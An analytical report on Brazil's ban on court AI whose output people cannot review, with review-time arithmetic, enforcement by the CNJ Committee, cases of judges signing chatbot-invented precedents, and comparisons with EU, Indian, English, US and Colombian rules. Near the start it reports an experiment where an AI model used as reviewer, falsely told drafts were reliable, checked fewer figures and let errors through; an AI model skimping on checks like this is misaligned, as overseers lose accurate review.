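Increasing review time from 10 to 20 minutes prevents 12 wrong decisions, at about 14 hours of work for each. The next ten minutes prevent only about five more, at 35 hours each, which may be worth it for disability pensions but hardly for routine notices. The assumed curve is surely too optimistic for some errors, because a judge who never opens the file will not find a missing argument however long they look at the draft.

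In this model, making errors easier to find is as good as adding time. If links to the file halved the average search time, ten minutes of review would catch 84% of errors instead of 60%. Lijo also expects people who trust a tool too much to work faster and miss more. A small experiment supported this, though the reviewer was an AI model. When Lijo told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

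The example also assumes that reviewers never make a correct draft wrong. If they wrongly changed the outcome in 2% of the 950 correct drafts, they would add 19 wrong decisions and nearly double the total.

### What fifty planted errors can show

A court has to test its reviewers to learn their catch rate. If it plants 50 errors and they catch 30, the estimated rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, from 46% to 74%. In the example, judges would therefore sign between 13 and 27 wrong decisions per 1,000 drafts. Planting four times as many errors only halves the width of the range, to between 53% and 67% if they again catch 60%.

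With fifty planted errors, a court can tell whether its reviewers catch most errors or hardly any, but it cannot rank individual judges. A judge who catches three out of five planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The test also takes more work than it seems. If the court puts 50 errors into 100 drafts, the review takes 17 hours, but the reviewers will soon notice that half the drafts are wrong and read with unusual care. To keep errors as rare as in the example, the court needs 1,000 test drafts, which take another 167 hours to review. It could spread this work over a year and among many judges.

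Comparing catch rates before and after a change, such as a new prompt or a cap on signing, requires even more planted errors. With 50 in each test, a rise from 60% to 70% could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the court would need about 350 in each test. Few courts could run tests that large alone, but several that use the same tool could share the test drafts and pool their results.

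## Have Brazil's courts carried out the rule?

Brazil's courts appear to have carried out the rule only partly. In December 2025, three months before the deadline for adapting existing projects, most courts either had not checked whether they complied with Resolution 615 or were still adapting to it, according to a National Committee survey. The survey result concerns the resolution as a whole. There is much less evidence about the ban on AI that people cannot review, partly because the courts that use the tools are also the first to judge whether those tools are lawful.

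### How a banned tool would come to light

Suppose a state court uses a program that writes and files orders in tax suits, and nobody can edit or stop an order. The court should notice this when it classifies the program. Article 10 also requires it to keep watching for forbidden tools, in case a later update removes a program's editing screen. Once the court finds the problem, it must discontinue the program and record its reasons on Sinapses, so that the Committee can try to prevent similar cases elsewhere.

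If the court insists that the program is low risk, someone else has to object. Under Article 5 of the CNJ's resolution, the bar association, prosecutors and other entitled bodies can petition the Committee when a program appears to violate fundamental rights. The Committee can also act on its own initiative. It can order an audit or an impact assessment, or move the program into the forbidden class.

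The Committee's internal rules, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), set the deadlines. The Committee's president assigns the petition to a member, who has 30 days to report and may get another 30. A voting member who wants more time to study the matter can then delay the vote for 15 days, or 30 with an extension. A disputed case could therefore take about three months, and the program could keep filing orders during that time unless the president took urgent measures.

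Raising a tool's risk class takes a majority of all voting members, but lowering it takes only a majority of those taking part. With eleven votes and a quorum of six, four members could lower a tool's class, but raising it would take six. This protects the courts' autonomy, but it seems the wrong way round. A court has little reason to put its own tool in too high a class, so most mistakes will be tools in too low a class.

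Courts must also report adverse events to the Committee within 72 hours of identifying them, with the causes and the steps taken. Article 42 covers incidents that harm a system's operation, the security of data or the service to the public, so an order that froze the wrong person's account should count. But the 72 hours begin only when someone identifies the incident, so the Committee is least likely to learn of errors in output that nobody reviews.

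The Committee cannot punish anyone, because Article 40 makes its monitoring non-disciplinary, but it can refer problems to the competent body. Diogenes, Ferraz and Trindade, in *Perspectivas éticas*, argue that the lack of explicit sanctions weakens the resolution. The criticism is fair for courts, because the resolution sets no penalty for a court that keeps a banned tool, but judges are still subject to ordinary discipline. Article 1 lets the CNJ give awards and funding priority to courts that collaborate on AI. It could require compliance with the ban for both.

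The Committee has a stronger power over commercial products. Under Article 16, it can forbid a chatbot that judges use through private subscriptions, or limit it to low-risk work, if it finds or has good reason to fear a breach of the conditions in Article 19. A single decision could affect judges across the country.

### A late start

The resolution took effect in July 2025, but the CNJ did not name the Committee's members until 27 August, in its *Portaria Nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025). They first met on 30 September, less than six months before the deadline for existing projects. Rodrigo Badaró replaced Daniela Madeira as the Committee's president in February 2026. The Committee's internal rules came in late April, about six weeks after the deadline.

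The delay mattered because the Committee is responsible for the criteria courts use to classify their tools (Article 9) and the guidelines for assessing the impact of high-risk ones (Article 14). When the resolution took effect, courts had the annex but no Committee to explain how to apply it.

At its first meeting, the Committee divided its work among five groups. According to the minutes, the CNJ's *Ata N. 2349177* (2025), the group on risk and audits planned to give each court a protocol for analysing its own systems rather than validate them itself. That is understandable, because the members do this work alongside their regular jobs for no extra pay. But a self-assessment form would not be enough to fulfil Article 16, which gives the Committee the task of ensuring that every AI system in the courts is audited before it goes into use and periodically afterwards, whenever possible.

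For its first three months, the Committee planned a report on how courts used AI and trained people in it, guidance on how to write instructions for language models, and a minimum syllabus for courses. None of these was an audit either. Badaró also proposed a channel for complaints about AI through the CNJ's ombudsman, which could have helped to uncover banned tools. The Committee left for later the question of whether this was legally feasible.

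Judges and CNJ officials hold all the votes on the Committee. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak but not vote. As of March 2026, the full member for civil society was the technology secretary of the Supreme Federal Court, with a law professor as substitute. People from the courts know the systems well, and members with a conflict of interest must stand aside. Still, the people who decide whether to ban a court's tool mostly work in courts and know the pressure of the backlog. The March 2026 amendment, CNJ Resolution 674, did not change this. It raised the number of CNJ councillors on the Committee from two to three and reserved one of those places for the councillor in charge of personal data.

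The Committee's president can dismiss a hopeless petition alone, unless it comes from the bar, prosecutors, public defenders or a federal agency. Those petitions must go to the whole Committee, which gives outsiders a useful protection.

### What 140 project descriptions can show

The most detailed look at individual projects came before the resolution. For *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, Caballero, Meier and colleagues (2024) at IDP, a teaching and research institute in Brasília, read the descriptions of all 140 AI projects on the CNJ's 2023 list. They classified each project under the CNJ's September 2024 draft.

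| Class under the September 2024 draft | Projects |
|---|---|
| Low risk only | 91 |
| High risk only | 26 |
| More than one class | 13 |
| Excessive risk | 2 |
| Description too poor to classify | 8 |

No project fell under the ban on AI that people cannot review. Both excessive-risk projects fell under the ban on profiling people to assess crimes. One was a system at the regional electoral court of Pernambuco that monitored posts on X and Reddit for false claims about elections and sent out corrections. The other was a tool the state court of Ceará was building to predict whether a victim of domestic violence would suffer further violence.

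The Ceará tool might be lawful today, depending on how it is used. The published resolution forbids such predictions only as grounds for judicial decisions, a limit the draft lacked. A court could presumably use the tool to decide which women to offer help first, but not to justify a ruling. Even the draft fit the electoral system poorly, because the system looked for claims that needed correcting, not crimes.

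The final text would probably also reduce the number of high-risk projects. One of the 26 was Intelligentia, which a regional federal court uses to find cases it must suspend while a superior court settles the same question. Like Victor, it would probably count as low risk under the final annex. Caballero and colleagues also counted any tool that influences the drafting of rulings as high risk, although the draft text put some of these tools in the low-risk class. They thought the CNJ should move those tools to the high-risk class.

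The zero for the review ban offers little reassurance, because the courts wrote the descriptions themselves, many in only a few lines, and the researchers deliberately ignored information from elsewhere. One of the projects they gave as an example of low risk was a regional labour court's tool that added automatic transcripts to its videos of hearings. The description did not mention whether anyone could correct the transcripts. The tool is probably low risk if staff can correct them, but it is banned if nobody can.

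Readers can usually tell from a description what a tool is for, so they can spot a program that ranks witnesses or reads emotions, but they can seldom tell whether people can change the result. Someone has to open the tool and try. The Committee could ask every court for a short recording of a user editing and rejecting an output, which would take a few minutes per tool.

The study is also old for this subject. Only three of the 140 projects used generative AI, though the researchers knew some judges were already using it on their own.

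### The survey of December 2025

The Committee then sent the courts two questionnaires, one about the institution and one about each project, and discussed the results on 5 December 2025. The minutes, the CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), give the main findings but not the number of courts that replied.

By then, the main technologies in use included generative AI such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. Most projects were in regular operation, and courts classed most of them as low risk. But most projects had no defined indicators of performance or impact, without which a court cannot tell whether its judges reject enough drafts.

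| Survey result | Related rule | Consequence for review |
|---|---|---|
| 34% of courts formally curated their data | Article 7 requires curation | Elsewhere, bad training examples are more likely to go unnoticed |
| 28% had no automatic record of AI use in decisions, and 23% did not record it specifically | Article 19 requires an automatic record | The court may not know which rulings to check |
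| 44% of courts had no repository of prompts | The resolution does not require one | Staff have no shared set of instructions to test and correct |
| 20% relied on personal accounts, free or paid | Article 19 allows private subscriptions if the court offers no suitable tool | The court has to trust users to report what they do |

If the two figures on records are based on the same group of respondents, about half of them could not reliably identify the rulings that AI had helped to write. This is the most serious result for human review because it rules out checking a random sample of those rulings.

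None of these results proves a breach, because courts still had until March 2026 to adapt their projects. Diogenes and colleagues argue that only courts got this extra time, and that judges and staff had to follow the rules from July 2025. The answers are probably fairly honest, since a court that wanted to look good would be unlikely to report that it had not assessed its compliance. But courts may have rated themselves too favorably on other points, such as when they described their tools as low risk.

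Registration was also poor. Sinapses held 55 projects, and most of the projects in the survey were unregistered or had no registration planned. Article 24 requires courts to register even low-risk tools before using them. Without registration, the Committee may not know that a tool exists, let alone whether people can review its output. The Committee noted strong growth in AI projects between 2024 and 2025. The earlier total of 140 projects came from a yearly survey that the CNJ displayed on the Sinapses site, so the drop to 55 does not mean that courts abandoned 85 tools.

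The minutes contain nothing about whether users can change what the tools produce, so the survey, like the IDP study, does not directly measure compliance with the ban. It suggests that many courts would struggle to prove that they comply if the Committee asked.

### Sinapses 2.0 and the annual report

The platform itself may be part of the trouble with registration. Sinapses began in 2017 at the state court of Rondônia as a way to manage AI models, and the CNJ adapted it for national use at the end of 2018. Resolution 615 still defines it as a place to store, test, train, distribute and audit models. That suits a classifier that a court has built, but a court cannot upload GPT or Gemini.

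At the December meeting, the Committee discussed a replacement called Sinapses 2.0, which would hold documents about the tools instead of the models themselves. Courts would enter information about the systems they build, buy or borrow, and about how they govern AI. They would keep this up to date, so the Committee would no longer need yearly surveys. The project had a technical team and a budget, and the Committee planned to discuss it again on 12 December.

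Sinapses 2.0 would help enforce the ban only if courts had to state who can change an output, at what point, and whether the output takes effect before anyone sees it. The Committee could then start by testing the tools whose answers raised concern. If courts only had to state whether they complied with Article 10, most would say that they did.

Article 18 also requires the Committee to publish a yearly report with audit results and an overview of AI in the courts. The Committee's review of the risk classes must cover tools that courts discontinued, discarded or found to be forbidden that year, so it should include any tool banned because people could not review it. A report that lists no banned tools would be reassuring only if someone had tested for them. The minutes of September and December 2025 mention no tool stopped under the ban, but the Committee had barely started work, and it is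 unclear whether any court has stopped one since.

### More use, little disclosure

Judges' use of AI has risen sharply since the rules took effect. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to CNJ data reported on 2 December 2026 (Motta, 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*). Disclosure in a ruling is optional, so the other judges are not breaking the rules. In November, the judges' school of Rio de Janeiro issued a manual that also says disclosure is optional and accepts AI in practically every stage of preparing a decision (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*).

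Low disclosure makes the ban harder for outsiders to enforce. The bar association can petition the Committee about a tool, but only after it learns of a problem, and its members seldom know which of their cases involved AI. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), write that decisive stages of judging still fall outside the resolution's control. As the title suggests, a tool that selects what a judge reads can shape a case before there is a draft to review.

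Some judges describe careful review. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved from a domestic violence court to a civil one in 2025. He accepted the move only because he was willing to use AI on the huge, repetitive caseload, and he and his staff worked out how to do so. He said this was not "a blind delegation" and that he always pressed his team to check everything. His account is believable, but it is one judge's description of his own practice, and a judge who signed drafts without reading them would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

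### The request to ban ChatGPT

In early 2023, someone asked the CNJ to adopt a stricter rule that would forbid judges to use ChatGPT to make or justify decisions and allow them to use it only for fun. The applicant argued that the Constitution gives people the right to a judgment from the competent authority, and that judges may not hand the power to judge to a program. Resolution 615 cites this case (0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000) in its preamble.

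The councillor in charge refused an interim ban in February 2023 for lack of evidence that judges were using the tool. In August, the CNJ's technical staff proposed four measures to reduce the risks of language models and suggested a working group to consider new rules. The CNJ's technology committee, under Bandeira de Mello, endorsed the staff's opinion. The committee considered the complaint procedurally flawed because the applicant had not challenged any specific act by a court, but it found the subject important enough to study.

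On 21 June 2024 the council unanimously rejected the request. In its decision, *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo* (2024), the CNJ left the matter to the working group already preparing the new rules. It also said the applicant had not shown any use of ChatGPT in Brazilian courts. That may have been true of the evidence in the file, but the CNJ had confirmed seven months earlier that it was investigating a judge over such use.

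The applicant lost but seems to have had some influence. The councillor wrote that judges must keep the power to review and control AI-generated decisions, which is close to the idea behind the later ban. The CNJ chose to let judges use language models and to forbid only tools that take this power away. Whether that was wise depends on whether judges use the power, and the first public case was not encouraging.

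### The judge in Acre

In 2023 a federal judge in the northern state of Acre signed a ruling based on precedents that ChatGPT had invented. It denied compensation to a public servant and attributed the precedents to the Superior Court of Justice. Diogenes and colleagues count eight non-existent cases. (They place the judge in Montes Claros, in Minas Gerais, but press reports from the time refer to Acre.)

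Nobody at the court seems to have looked up the precedents before the judge signed. According to Neri's *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (2023), the losing side's lawyer looked them up and reported the ruling to the regional inspectorate. The head of the inspectorate sent a circular about the incident to the region's judges. The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023) reported that on 13 November the authorities confirmed the CNJ was investigating and called the case the first of its kind in the country.

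The judge told the CNJ that a "trusted advisor" had written the ruling with the help of AI, according to ABS-CBN's *Brazil judge under probe for AI errors in ruling*. Under the present rules, this explanation would not excuse the judge, but it might reduce the penalty, since trusting an experienced assistant is less serious than knowingly signing false citations. It is unclear how the inquiry ended.

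The ban on unreviewable AI would probably not have prevented any of this. The advisor and the judge could both have changed every word ChatGPT wrote, so on the narrow reading the tool was lawful. The mistake would now breach the judge's duty of review under Article 19. A simple citation check before signing would have done more good than the ban.

### Later cases

In both the Acre case and the 2024 criminal judgment that a clerk prepared with ChatGPT, the judge relied on text from a member of staff. The judge whose output reportedly jumped to 969 decisions in a month had a different problem, because that number left little time to review each decision.

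*Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (Pedrosa, 2026) reported that a court in Santa Catarina published an order in September 2026 that still contained the instructions to the AI. The court presumably left them in by accident, which suggests that whoever signed the order did not read the final text closely, even though the resolution had been in force for over a year. The mistake is weaker evidence that the decision was wrong, because someone might have checked the reasoning in an earlier draft and then pasted the wrong version.

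The few known cases are a poor guide to how often judges skip the review. They came to light because a precedent did not exist, an output figure was implausible or the instructions had been left in the text. An unreviewed ruling that ignores the losing party's best argument is harder to spot because it looks much like an ordinary bad ruling. If judges and clerks learn to delete leftover instructions and run a citation checker, there may be fewer scandals even if they read the drafts no more carefully.

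### What discipline can do

A complaint about a judge usually starts with the inspectorate of the judge's own court. According to an August 2026 CNJ bulletin, the CNJ does not interfere in a disciplinary case that a court is still handling unless something about the case is unlawful or plainly absurd. The CNJ's national inspectorate can step in directly if one person at the court has closed a complaint, but a one-year time limit applies if a panel closed it. These rules matter for AI cases because a local inspectorate may see an invented precedent as a clerk's slip, as the regional inspectorate did with the criminal judgment of 2024.

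Another bulletin from August 2026 describes a new procedure for conduct serious enough to be incompatible with being a judge. The CNJ removes the judge from duty on reduced pay and sends the case to the federal government's lawyers, who ask the Supreme Federal Court to end the judge's tenure. The procedure is not specific to AI. One unchecked citation would be unlikely to lead to it, but it would be more plausible if a judge knowingly signed hundreds of unread rulings.

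Disciplining judges is a slow way to enforce human review, and it leaves the judgment in place. The council cannot correct even an unlawful judgment, as the national inspectorate of the CNJ (2024) confirmed when ruling on a complaint against a judge. Someone who loses a case because of an invented precedent has to appeal, even if the judge is disciplined.

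## How do other legal systems handle the same problem?

Brazil bans court AI whose outputs people cannot review, and few other authorities ban AI on that basis. Some ban particular uses of AI in court even if a judge can correct the output. The European Union requires human oversight of permitted tools and gives people a right against certain automated decisions. The judiciaries of England and the United States rely mainly on guidance about how judges should work.

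### Banning a use

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued an AI policy for the state's district courts. Judges and staff may never use AI to reach findings, grant relief or decide a case. For other work they may use only approved tools, and courts must record each use and how a person checked the output. Anyone who breaks the policy can face discipline.

Kerala's policy covers a judge who asks a chatbot who should win, thinks about the answer and adopts it. Brazil's ban does not, because that judge could have rejected the answer. Kerala's records should also be more useful than Brazil's logs, which have to show the extent of human supervision only for high-risk tools. But Kerala's rule is hard to enforce against a judge who consults a chatbot on a phone. Compliance with Brazil's ban is easier to check, at least on the narrow reading, because an inspector can open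 the tool and try to change a result.

France has had a narrower ban since 1978. When its courts assess someone's conduct, they may not base the decision on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict crimes solely from a person's profile or personality traits. Both are closer to Brazil's ban on profiling than to its ban on unreviewable AI, and neither would stop a court from using a program that files orders in tax suits and lets nobody edit them.

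### Requiring oversight of a permitted tool

The EU's AI Act allows most AI in courts but classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. *Recital 61*, a part of the act's preamble reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, gives reasons that include the risks of bias, error and opacity.

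High-risk systems must comply with Article 14 on human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
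- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14's power to override comes close to the review clause of Brazil's ban, but its other requirements go further. For example, if judges can edit every draft a tool produces but aren't told that it often misreads scanned contracts, the tool would satisfy the narrow reading of the ban but would probably breach Article 14.

Article 14 names automation bias, which Brazil's ban does not, but it requires little action to counter it. The provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a warning on the screen and a page in the manual might be enough. Nobody has to measure whether judges accept wrong drafts. Training people about the bias only partly helped in the flight experiments.

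Article 26 requires the court, as the system's user, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge with three seconds to review each draft could argue that "support" includes time, though this is not explicit in the act.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, while Brazil's ban covers every AI tool in the courts that the CNJ oversees. Article 14 also deals with oversight while a system is in use, and a separate article of the Act covers training data.

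### Which court tools are high-risk in Europe?

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives worked examples of court tools. The examples appear to come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. They are not binding, but they are the best guide to how Europe would treat the kinds of tools that Brazilian courts use.

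| Tool | Brazil's Resolution 615 | EU AI Act, following the Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses the facts and law, then drafts the ruling | High risk if it reaches the conclusion, low risk if it writes up the judge's | High risk |
| Finds precedents that fit the facts and suggests how they apply | Finding them is low risk if a person still assesses them, but applying them is high risk | High risk |
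| Sorts new claims by subject | Low risk if a person supervises it | Exempt from the high-risk rules |
| Corrects the style of a judge's text | Low risk | Exempt from the high-risk rules |
| Transcribes hearings | Low risk if a person makes the final check | Not high risk |

Brazil and the EU differ most in how human review affects a tool's risk classification. In Brazil, a judge's supervision helps qualify a drafting tool as low-risk. The European Commission treats review as a requirement for high-risk tools, not a reason to classify them as low-risk. A program that sorts claims loses its exemption from the high-risk class if it also recommends whether a case is admissible, beyond purely technical checks, "even if this is later reviewed by court staff". STJ Logos, which helps Brazil's Superior Court of Justice analyse whether appeals are admissible, would therefore probably be high-risk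 in the EU.

Europe's approach seems better here. If a tool counts as low risk because people check it, a court has to assume the checking works before knowing whether it does.

The Commission's approach also avoids a weakness in Brazil's annex, which classes preparatory tasks as low risk even when they lead up to high-risk work. One of the Commission's examples is a system for repetitive cases that first extracts facts and groups similar claims, then finds earlier rulings, and finally suggests text for the decision. The first step on its own could be exempt as preparation. But the Commission would assess the whole system together because its combined output may influence the result, so a supplier could not escape the rules by splitting the system into modules.

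Brazil's rule is stricter than the EU's on transcription. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript could affect someone's rights, but it does not count transcription as help with interpreting facts or law. Article 14 would therefore not prevent a European court from using a transcription program whose text nobody could correct, but Brazil's rule would prevent a Brazilian court from doing so.

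### Europe's rules start in December 2027

The rules for high-risk court systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* they will apply from 2 December 2027. Brazil's ban took effect more than two years before that date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delay. In its preamble, the EU's legislators blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Standards matter because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the act. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament has since updated.

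Under the same regulation, organisations that supply or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, but must take measures to support that knowledge.

### Giving the affected person a right

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to courts as well as companies since 2018. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A law can authorise such decisions if it protects the person's rights. A contract or the person's explicit consent can also justify them, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

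If a program refused a pensioner's claim, she could invoke a right under the GDPR. Brazil's ban applies to courts and gives individuals no such right. The GDPR also lets people subject to such automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", while a Brazilian litigant may never learn that the court used AI.

Article 22 also has gaps. It protects people but not companies. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would usually have to raise an Article 22 objection before a court. A parliament could also authorise fully automated payment orders, with safeguards, whereas Brazilian courts cannot use them unless Congress or the CNJ changes the rules.

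The word "solely" looks like the largest gap, because a court could simply have a person sign at the end of the process. In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Brazil's own data protection law contains a similar but weaker right. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. The original 2018 text required a human to carry out the review, but the current version, which became law in 2019, does not. Its wording would allow another program to do the review.

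The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among the member states had left this change out.

### When a score becomes the decision

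In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how far Article 22 reaches. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

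The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that OQ might get no explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to the order as reported by the law firm Michalsons, this applies when the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the test as whether clients give the score a "determining role". The evidence came from the Wiesbaden court, which had described how a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

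The CJEU ruled against SCHUFA based on what lenders actually did with its credit scores, even though a bank employee could presumably have approved a loan despite a poor score.

The SCHUFA test is close to the wide reading of absolute reliance in Brazil's ban, under which a tool is unlawful if it replaces the user's judgement in practice. Suppose a court's tool recommends refusing 400 disability claims, and the judges refuse 396 of them. On the narrow reading, the tool is lawful because the judges could have granted all 400. Under the SCHUFA test, the fact that the judges followed 99% of the recommendations would be a reason to treat the tool's recommendation as the decision.

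The SCHUFA test might cover more than the wide reading, because a judge who departs from the tool in four cases out of 400 draws strongly on it but does not depend on it absolutely. Its consequences are milder, though, because a European court could keep using the tool if a law authorised the automated decision and protected the people affected, whereas a Brazilian court must discontinue a banned tool.

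As with override rates, frequent agreement with a tool does not prove that judges rely on it, because the tool may have been right. A court applying the SCHUFA test to judges would need other evidence, such as whether they noticed errors planted in the tool's output. The court in SCHUFA did not need such evidence about the banks, because lenders buy credit scores to rely on them.

Applying the ruling to a court would also extend it beyond its facts. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and much of the CJEU's concern was that neither could give OQ an explanation. A judge must give reasons for a decision and can be overturned if those reasons are bad. These safeguards address part of the concern, but not all of it if a tool also wrote the reasons.

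### Due process in Colombia and Wisconsin

Courts can also apply rights that are much older than AI. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on whether a health insurer had to waive the fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT questions, including whether such a child was exempt, and included its answers in his ruling, which favored the child.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that a judge's use of ChatGPT had not breached due process. He had already reached and justified his decision before using it, so it had not replaced him. The court still ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines on generative AI, which that body did in December 2024.

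The Colombian test depends on what the judge did and in what order. It could cover a judge who asks ChatGPT first and copies the answer, even though Brazil's ban, on the narrow reading, would not apply because ChatGPT's output is easy to change. The test also protects the parties directly, since a breach of due process can undo the ruling. Its weakness is that it requires proof of how the judge used the chatbot. The Cartagena judge printed his questions and the answers, but a judge who hid them would be much harder to catch.

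In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing case that Green criticises, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Nobody outside the company that made the tool could fully examine it. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS score and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

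The court upheld the sentence, but held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges who use one must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn judges of several limits, including that the method is secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the scores classify minority offenders.

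Both *Loomis* and SCHUFA depended on whether a score determined the outcome, but the courts relied on different evidence. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks generally behaved. The Wisconsin court accepted as sufficient the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. A judge can believe this and be wrong, particularly after seeing the score. Brazil's courts avoid this question for tools that predict reoffending, because Article 10 bars rulings based on such predictions.

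### Guiding judges' conduct

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. Their fifteen principles include human oversight, auditability and the ability to contest results. The guidelines are not binding, but many countries have nothing else. In an earlier UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems, 44% had used AI tools for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

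The judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance on AI in October 2025. Judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name. The guidance accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, recommends against it for legal research and analysis, and warns about hidden instructions in documents. Judges generally do not have to disclose that they used AI.

Some judges disclose their use of AI anyway. In a tax case in September 2025, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and not used AI for legal research. The losing party can learn from two or three sentences like this what the tool did and who checked it, which they can't learn from a general notice on a Brazilian court's website.

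The US federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. It allows judges and staff to experiment with AI, cautions them against delegating decisions to it, and recommends that they independently verify everything it generates. The guidance also encourages individual courts to write their own policies.

California went further with a binding rule that took effect in September 2025. Any state court that allows generative AI had to adopt a policy by 15 December of that year. The policy must require reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct mistakes, ban entering confidential information into public systems, and provide for disclosure when the public receives material written entirely by AI. But judges' work on cases, where a mistake would matter most, falls under a separate standard that is only advisory, presumably to protect judges' independence.

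Three failures show how the approaches differ:

| Failure | Brazil's ban, on the narrow reading | EU rules, once fully in force | Kerala's policy | Guidance in England and the US federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program decides claims, and nobody can change the result | Banned | Breaches Article 14, and Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applies | Forbidden | Contrary to guidance |
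| A judge signs editable AI rulings unread | Not covered | Article 22 may apply, because the signature is a token gesture | Forbidden | Contrary to guidance |
| A clerk pastes in a precedent that a chatbot invented | Not covered | Probably not covered if a person decided the case | Forbidden | Contrary to guidance |

Guidance covers all three, but England and the US federal courts have no specific penalty for ignoring it. Brazil covers the second and third through the judge's duty of review in Articles 19 and 20 of Resolution 615. That duty works much like a rule of conduct.

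### Two American orders and an Indian one

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Both explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley made public in October.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the opinion went out before the usual review. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had only told staff orally. He replaced the oral ban with a written policy for clerks and interns.

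Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to statements that were not in the file. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had published it before final review. He now requires a second clerk to check every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

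Wingate's changes look more useful than Neals's. A clerk cannot print a case that does not exist, but Neals's intern had broken an existing ban and might have broken a written one too. The second clerk may help less than hoped, because a second crew member did not help in the flight experiments. Printing cases would also not have caught most of the errors in Wingate's order, which were about the parties and the file.

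A 2026 case in India raised the harder question of what should happen to a ruling that cites invented precedents but gets the law right. A trial judge in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, had relied on non-existent judgments from an AI tool in a property dispute. The state's high court accepted that she had acted in good faith and let the order stand because she had applied the correct legal principles. In February 2026, the Supreme Court of India took a stricter view, saying that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error in deciding.

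The high court's approach spares the parties a second hearing that would probably end the same way. But the losing party had a right to reasons it could check, and some of the reasons it received referred to things that do not exist. Calling every such case misconduct may be too strict, since a judge who fears discipline for an honest mistake has a reason to hide it. McNall's disclosure and the two Americans' letters are useful because they show other courts what went wrong or what a judge checked.

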